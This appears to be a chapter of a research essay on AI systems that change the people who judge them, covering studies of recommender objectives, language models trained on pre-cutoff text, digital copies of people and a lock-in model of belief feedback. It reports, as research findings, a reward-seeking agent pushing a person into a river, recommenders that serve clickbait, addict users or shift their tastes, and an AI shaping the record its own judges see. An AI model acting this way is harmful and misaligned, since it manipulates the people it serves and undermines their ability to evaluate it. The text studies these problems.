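In the simplest test, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

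That flexibility lets an agent benefit from changes it causes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, so its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. They think adapting in this way is often desirable. It is less attractive in a recommender, because if each decision starts from the user's present tastes, a man whom one diet video has converted by accident will be shown more of them. Previous oracle answers caused a similar problem when people renewed the fork at each question.

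Designers can estimate the natural course by simulating a default policy they trust, by applying a rule about how people's tastes usually change, or by holding tastes fixed. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs are special cases of their method, including models of the original user and reward functions that depend on what would have happened without the AI. They also point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effect the objective is meant to maximise. That would require someone who has watched the diet videos but has the tastes of a person who hasn't, so designers must rely on a simulation or extra assumptions.

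Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the service showed them, and those who clicked came back more often. They treated users' tastes, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because earning loyalty through good service seems fair. All three ways of estimating the natural course slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two.

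None of them stopped the change, and even a random recommender altered people's tastes somewhat. Tastes shifted faster when users saw the same topic repeatedly, and an accurate recommender tends to repeat topics. So the method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but withstands any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. But they consider stability hard to prove, and note that the earlier designs also depended on it implicitly.

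### A reader who trusts the news

By 2024, there were several ways to judge an AI that changes people, and each had a plausible argument behind it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight of them in the paper that introduced Bob and Derek. Their model is a Markov decision process in which a person's state of mind, θ, can change along with the rest of the world. θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI, including moods and beliefs. If R(θ, t) is the score that someone in state θ gives to what the AI does at step t, three of the objectives are:

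- **Initial:** add up R(θ₀, t), where θ₀ is the person's state at the start.
- **Natural-shift:** add up the average of R(θ, t) over the states the person might have been in at step t if the AI had done nothing.
- **Real-time:** add up R(θₜ, t), where θₜ is the person's actual state at step t.

One of their examples is a news reader who enjoys clickbait until it destroys her trust in the service. Suppose that while she trusts it, she gives 3 points to a news story and 5 to a piece of clickbait. After one piece of clickbait she becomes disillusioned, and from then on gives 2 points to news and 0 to clickbait. Over ten posts, the totals are:

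| Posts | Initial or natural-shift | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten news stories | 30 | 30 |
| Nine news stories, then clickbait | 32 | 32 |
| Ten pieces of clickbait | 50 | 5 |

If the service shows news by default, the reader would have kept her trust without the recommender's clickbait. The initial and natural-shift objectives therefore both score all ten posts by a trusting reader's tastes, and a recommender maximizing either one shows clickbait every time. The counterfactual reader never sees clickbait, so she never learns that it is worthless. The real-time objective does better because it includes the actual reader's disappointment.

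It does so only if the recommender looks far enough ahead. A recommender that looks only one step ahead would choose clickbait immediately, since 5 is more than 3. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored recommenders that plan further ahead. But they also prove that, in a simple class of cases, if a permanently changed person can be satisfied better on average than the original one, the real-time objective always rewards changing that person once the AI plans far enough ahead. A recommender that avoids clickbait by planning further ahead may therefore get more reward by addicting its users.

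In another example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once a nudge has energised her, she gives 100 to each further nudge and −100 to being left alone. If the trainer stops, she becomes tired again. Over five steps, nudging scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 on the real-time objective, and doing nothing scores 50. But the tired Diana would score five nudges at −500.

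Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, and few would want an AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues gave the two examples exactly the same mathematical structure, so no formula that uses only the scores and how they change can treat them differently. We judge them differently because of what we think of exercise and conspiracy theories.

They also tried two more cautious objectives. One maximises the real-time score but forbids any change to how people's states of mind would have developed. The other, which they call ParetoUD, allows influence only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. The table shows what the AI does under each objective, with Bob starting out sceptical:

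| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News until the last post | Nudges her |
| No influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |
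| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |

The last two do no harm in these examples, but they never do anything except the default. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. They used small invented cases in which they knew exactly how people would change. Such cases can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail with real users. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

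Kanwal and Tran built on this work in 2026. They argue that once a model includes changing preferences, defining alignment requires deciding which of those preferences should count. They would therefore include how people's evaluations change in what the AI has to get right. On this view, designers could object to how the man came to love the diet even if he enjoyed every video. The designers would still have to say which ways of changing are acceptable, and the case of Diana suggests that they can't determine this from her scores.

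### From tastes to considered verdicts

Unlike the designers of the AI of 2030, a recommender's designers can create part of the counterfactual world. They could give one user in a hundred a random feed and watch how those users' tastes develop. But these users would hear about the normal feed from friends who use it, so the recommender could still influence their tastes.

The simulations also avoid the mismatch of problems. In the 2022 experiments by Carroll and colleagues, each item and each user's tastes are lists of numbers, and multiplying the two lists gives the item's value to that user. A simulated user who has seen only cookery videos therefore has a definite opinion of every other video the service could offer. This assumption is reasonable for a gardening video, but not for a question about digital minds when the person has never met one.

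The simulated users don't learn facts either. Their tastes move towards whatever the service is likely to satisfy, so a designer loses nothing important by discouraging the change. Real people's tastes also change because they learn things. Suppose one of the diet videos leads the man to discover that wheat makes him ill. A service that then stops offering him bread recipes is failing him if it is judged by his natural tastes. The counterfactual agent that kept delivering radioactive diamonds had the same fault.

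Stability may also be harder to count on over a long deliberation. The argument that political beliefs are stable relies on people hearing from many sides. If one AI, or many copies of it, becomes everyone's adviser, its unintended effects could all push people's beliefs in the same direction for ten years.

Deliberation could also do better than a recommender at finding out whether people would welcome a change in themselves. The tired Diana can rate a nudge, but the model gives her no direct way to say whether she would like to become the energetic Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people judge such changes explicitly. Clicks are a poor way to express these judgements, but deliberators could put them into words. The man with the cookery videos might likewise tell the service when he joins that it may try to interest him in gardening, but that he doesn't want it to sell him a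 miracle cure, however much he might come to enjoy the videos promoting it.

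## Language models trained on dated text: how snapshots age

The simulated users in recommender research have tastes but no knowledge that could go out of date. To see how a snapshot ages, it would help to question someone who had heard nothing since a given day. Researchers have built two rough substitutes. Some language models learn only from text written before a chosen date. Others imitate particular living people, and their accuracy can be checked against those people's later answers.

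### Models that stop at a date

An ordinary language model is a poor stand-in for someone from 1913 because it was also trained on text about later events. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare it to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who can't forget the war that followed, and they argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. They trained their own models, Ranke-4B, only on text written before a cutoff date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that the Ranke cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946 and that the training text totals 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

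Luo and colleagues trained a larger model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained an even larger one, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931.

A modern model can sound convincingly old. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the modern model Kimi K3 came closer to the intended date than talkie, with an error of 6.6 years compared with 12.6, though talkie scored higher for human authenticity. But a snapshot of 1930 must lack knowledge of 1945, and a model can sound like 1930 without meeting that requirement.

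An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), went back much further. It further trained Llama 3, a modern model, on historical text to produce two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These models pick up a century's language, but they aren't ignorant of later history, because they started with everything Llama 3 had learned about it. One of the project's tests measures how well an AI anticipates moral progress, with a higher score the closer the AI's values come to those of later centuries. This treats later values as better, which anyone who prefers an early snapshot would dispute.

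Even a strict cutoff lets some later facts through, because some old books have modern introductions and some catalogue dates are wrong. In a forum exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), Göttlich said that his team drops documents with doubtful dates, assumes the latest date when several are possible, and checks during training that the model is learning facts from before the cutoff but none from after it. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to library records that gave the year a series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

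They also asked five dated models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. In each range below, the lower figure counts answers with the right year and correct further details, and the higher figure requires only the details:

| Model | Text ends | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
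| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

Finding no leaks in the smaller models means little, because a model that can't recall what it was supposed to learn wouldn't recall a leaked fact either. Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked too, which would be hard to detect.

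Modern influence can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie for this on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had one modern Claude model grade its answers and another chat with it. After the grading, an earlier version of talkie, a snapshot from 1930, answered in listicles, as AI assistants often do. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited sample answers to words from the old source passage, apart from a few function words such as "the".

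### Facts, concepts and values

Dated models help to separate three sources of staleness: lost facts, missing concepts and changed values.

Levine and colleagues measured lost facts by calculating how improbable talkie found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. The descriptions became more surprising after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This would be fairly good news for a ten-year-old snapshot if the first decade or two really do the least damage. But talkie has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which may make the 1940s look less surprising than they should. The average is also a poor guide to the effect of a single unexpected development, such as cheap digital minds.

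A model's cutoff may also make it seem more current than it is. A project description quoted in the forum thread *On what data is it trained?* says that Ranke-4B-1913, when asked about the gravest dangers to peace, names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions, as a newspaper reader of 1913 might have. A participant objected that text up to 1913 includes everything back to Homer, so the model needn't represent the views of 1913. TypewriterLM has a similar problem. Most of its text dates from 1800 to 1900, so its typical source is decades older than its cutoff.

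A missing concept is harder to fix than a missing fact. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875 that explained a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Telling this model how many computers exist would not help much. Similarly, a deliberator from 2030 who reads that owners pause their digital minds overnight might picture employees going home to sleep.

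Examples can teach part of a concept. The language model Talkie learned from text that predates digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed it some short Python programs and asked it to write more. Given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. A report could use worked examples to teach the deliberators in the same way, but they might understand little beyond the cases chosen for them.

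Changed values are even harder to assess. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about contested moral questions. The two models' completions were on opposite sides for ten of them. Talkie's completions described spanking a misbehaving child as justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour, and marriage between people of different races as unsuccessful.

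Ten out of 12 overstates how far values in general have moved, because the researchers looked for contested questions and based some of them on the survey items where public opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also often avoided taking a side until they restricted its possible answers. It is also unclear how well talkie represents 1930. It matched the direction of the earliest available result on only five of the eight questions taken from old Gallup polls, and those polls date from after its cutoff.

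A verdict made without a relevant fact is worse, but a later change in values may be a gain or a loss. An older verdict on spanking is out of date if people have since learned how it affects children. But if an AI has given people a taste for owning digital minds, their older verdict on owning them may be better than their new one.

People may not accept the older verdict, though. In the main part of their study, Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5. The talkie group lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. But they were not noticeably more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say they had reconsidered their own values. The public of 2040 might likewise treat a verdict from 2030 as evidence of what people used to think.

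### Copies of living people

Nobody can ask the people of 1930 whether talkie speaks for them, but living people can be asked about their copies. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also gave them surveys. A language model then used this material to answer other questions as each person would. The table shows how often different methods matched the person's original answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes:

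| Source of the answer | Match |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Copy given only age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Copy given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Another model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

In the last row, people gave a different answer to about one question in five after only two weeks. Little of that can be staleness, because the world rarely changes much in that time. Most of it comes from people wavering or answering carelessly. This affects any scheme that relies on a recorded person. QACI, for example, records a single day, so the choice of day could change a fair number of verdicts on questions like these. Recording the user on several days would show the designers which of her answers were steady.

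The copies were much less accurate at predicting what people do. In economic games with real money, the richer copies had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues found that the copies behaved too much like rational players maximising their earnings. The copies' attitudes also matched their political ideology more closely than real people's do. A panel of such copies might therefore split along party lines on digital minds when the people themselves would not.

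*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that copies of another 2,058 Americans matched about 72% of their answers, or 88% of the rate at which the people matched their own answers two weeks apart. The same calculation for Park and colleagues gives about 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these copies reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested.

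Two weeks is too short to show how a copy ages. A better test uses a panel survey, which questions the same people for years. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds copies of 6,276 people from panel answers they gave before 2023 and tests the copies on the same people's later answers. Sorting the errors by year would show whether a copy gets worse with time, but researchers would also need to know how much the people's own answers had changed over the same years. Suppose a copy matches 72% of a person's answers in the first year and 62% in the tenth, while the person's agreement with their own original answers falls from 80% to 70%. The copy would still be about as faithful to the original person as before, and the ten-point drop would come from the person having changed.

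### Should the snapshot be earlier?

More than a billion people now use AI, so even a snapshot from 2030 would show the influence of earlier assistants. A snapshot from before chatbots became common would show much less.

The persuasion experiments showed that an AI can shift opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask what happens when the AI also learns from the people it influences. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and she treats it as independent evidence, although her own belief is part of it. She becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and the AI passes her added confidence on to everyone. This loop feeds itself when

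(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product of all three numbers is 1. If either weight is higher, the group is certain never to settle on the true value, however much evidence its members collect.

The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up. It also assumes that users talk only to the AI and never notice that they are counting their own beliefs twice. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each member as a group grows, so the condition may be avoidable even with millions of users.

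They looked for signs of the loop in more than 800,000 ChatGPT conversations from a single year, measuring how varied the ideas in users' messages were on topics related to morality, politics or religion. The trend turned downwards each time a new version of the model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

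These results could have other explanations. For example, people may have begun using new versions of the chatbot for different tasks, which would change what they type. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They also note that findings are mixed on whether recommender systems create echo chambers. So the evidence that AI has already narrowed what a whole population thinks is still weak.

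For the AI that starts in 2030, the designers could choose among snapshots such as these:

| Snapshot | AI influence it contains | What its people lack in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Recommender systems, but hardly any chatbots | 19 years of events, and everyday experience of talking to machines |
| 2026 | A few years of chatbots | 14 years of events |
| 2030 | More years of chatbots, but not the new AI | Ten years of events, including the arrival of digital minds |
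| 2039 | Nine years of the new AI | One year of events |

The main argument for a 2021 snapshot is that designers can give the deliberators facts from after the snapshot but cannot remove an influence from before it. Once an assistant has shaped how someone thinks about machines, nobody can say exactly what that person would have thought otherwise.

But people from 2021 would need a much longer report. Before they could read about digital minds, someone would have to explain how people live with chatbots and choose the comparisons and examples. If the AI writes this explanation, it regains some of the influence that the early date was meant to exclude. An early snapshot is therefore worth having only if the designers can control the report better than they could control people's exposure to AI.

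It is also too late to interview the people of 2021, so designers would have to rely on surviving records, such as the survey answers people gave before 2023, when ChatGPT was at most a few weeks old. Those answers contain less detail about a person than a two-hour interview. The language model that turns them into a copy of the person has usually learned from later text, some of it written by AI. Yakura and colleagues suggest the cleaner method of taking a dated model, training it further on one person's writings up to a certain day, and testing it on what that person wrote afterwards.

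### Measuring how far a report can help

Talkie's answers show where a deliberation in 1930 might start, but the proposals in earlier sections depend on where it would end, after people had learned new facts and had time to think. Someone who approved of spanking in 1930 might have changed their mind after reading the later research and discussing it for a month.

Text models are weak evidence about such a deliberation. They learn from published writing, so they over-represent people who could write and get into print. Small changes in wording can also change how they interpret a question. When Yakura and colleagues asked talkie about a woman ending a pregnancy, it interpreted this as childbirth until they added "deliberately". Talkie is also too small to keep a long conversation coherent, so a failure to reconsider might reflect its size rather than the date of its training text. Expert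 judgement is not a reliable check either, since two humanities scholars who read passages for Grigorian and Yaghoobian mistook about 40% of the genuine Victorian ones for machine-written text.

An experiment could still measure how much of the gap a report closes. Researchers would put 100 moral and political questions to talkie, choosing questions for which later polls exist. They would ask each question once without a report and once with a report of later events that left out later opinions. For comparison they could use talkie's "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues built with the same design but trained on text from the web. If A is the number of answers that agree with the later majority, then:

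recovery = (A with report − A without report) ÷ (A of modern twin − A without report)

Suppose talkie agrees with the later majority on 40 questions without a report and 60 with one, and its twin agrees on 80. The recovery is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. Testing facts and explanations in separate reports could show what talkie had been missing. If bare facts raise the score only to 45, but explanations with worked examples raise it to 60, then most of the gain depended on concepts.

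The researchers would also need to test talkie with a second report, equally true, made up of facts chosen to count against the later majority's view. If this report moved talkie just as far in the other direction, the 50% would show only that talkie shifts toward whatever report it is given. Even a genuine recovery would bring talkie closer to later opinion, which may be wrong.

A gap of almost a century is much longer than the ten years between 2030 and 2040. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a set of Polish models trained on text from before 1918, also describes ChronoGPT, a series with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could give the 2014 version a report on the following decade and compare its answers with those of the 2024 version. They would have to keep the report short for smaller models such as TypewriterLM, which can take in only 8,192 tokens (roughly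 6,000 words) at a time.

A stricter comparison would be between copies of living people and those people's later answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, using data from 1,177 Americans who answered questions in at least eight of 16 rounds between April 2020 and January 2021. The researchers varied whether the copies' instructions included the survey date, the state of the pandemic and recent events, which together amount to a very short report.

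Yakura and colleagues also propose an experiment that resembles a forked world more than a snapshot. Researchers would take a model trained on text up to 1930 and continue training two copies of it up to 1950, one on a record that includes the Second World War and one on a record without it. Almost everything written in those years refers to the war, so deleting the references wouldn't leave enough text. Somebody would have to invent the writing of a peaceful 1940s, and researchers couldn't check it against any archive. A model of the 2030s without the AI would also need an invented record, and if the AI wrote that record, it would be choosing what its own judges had lived through.
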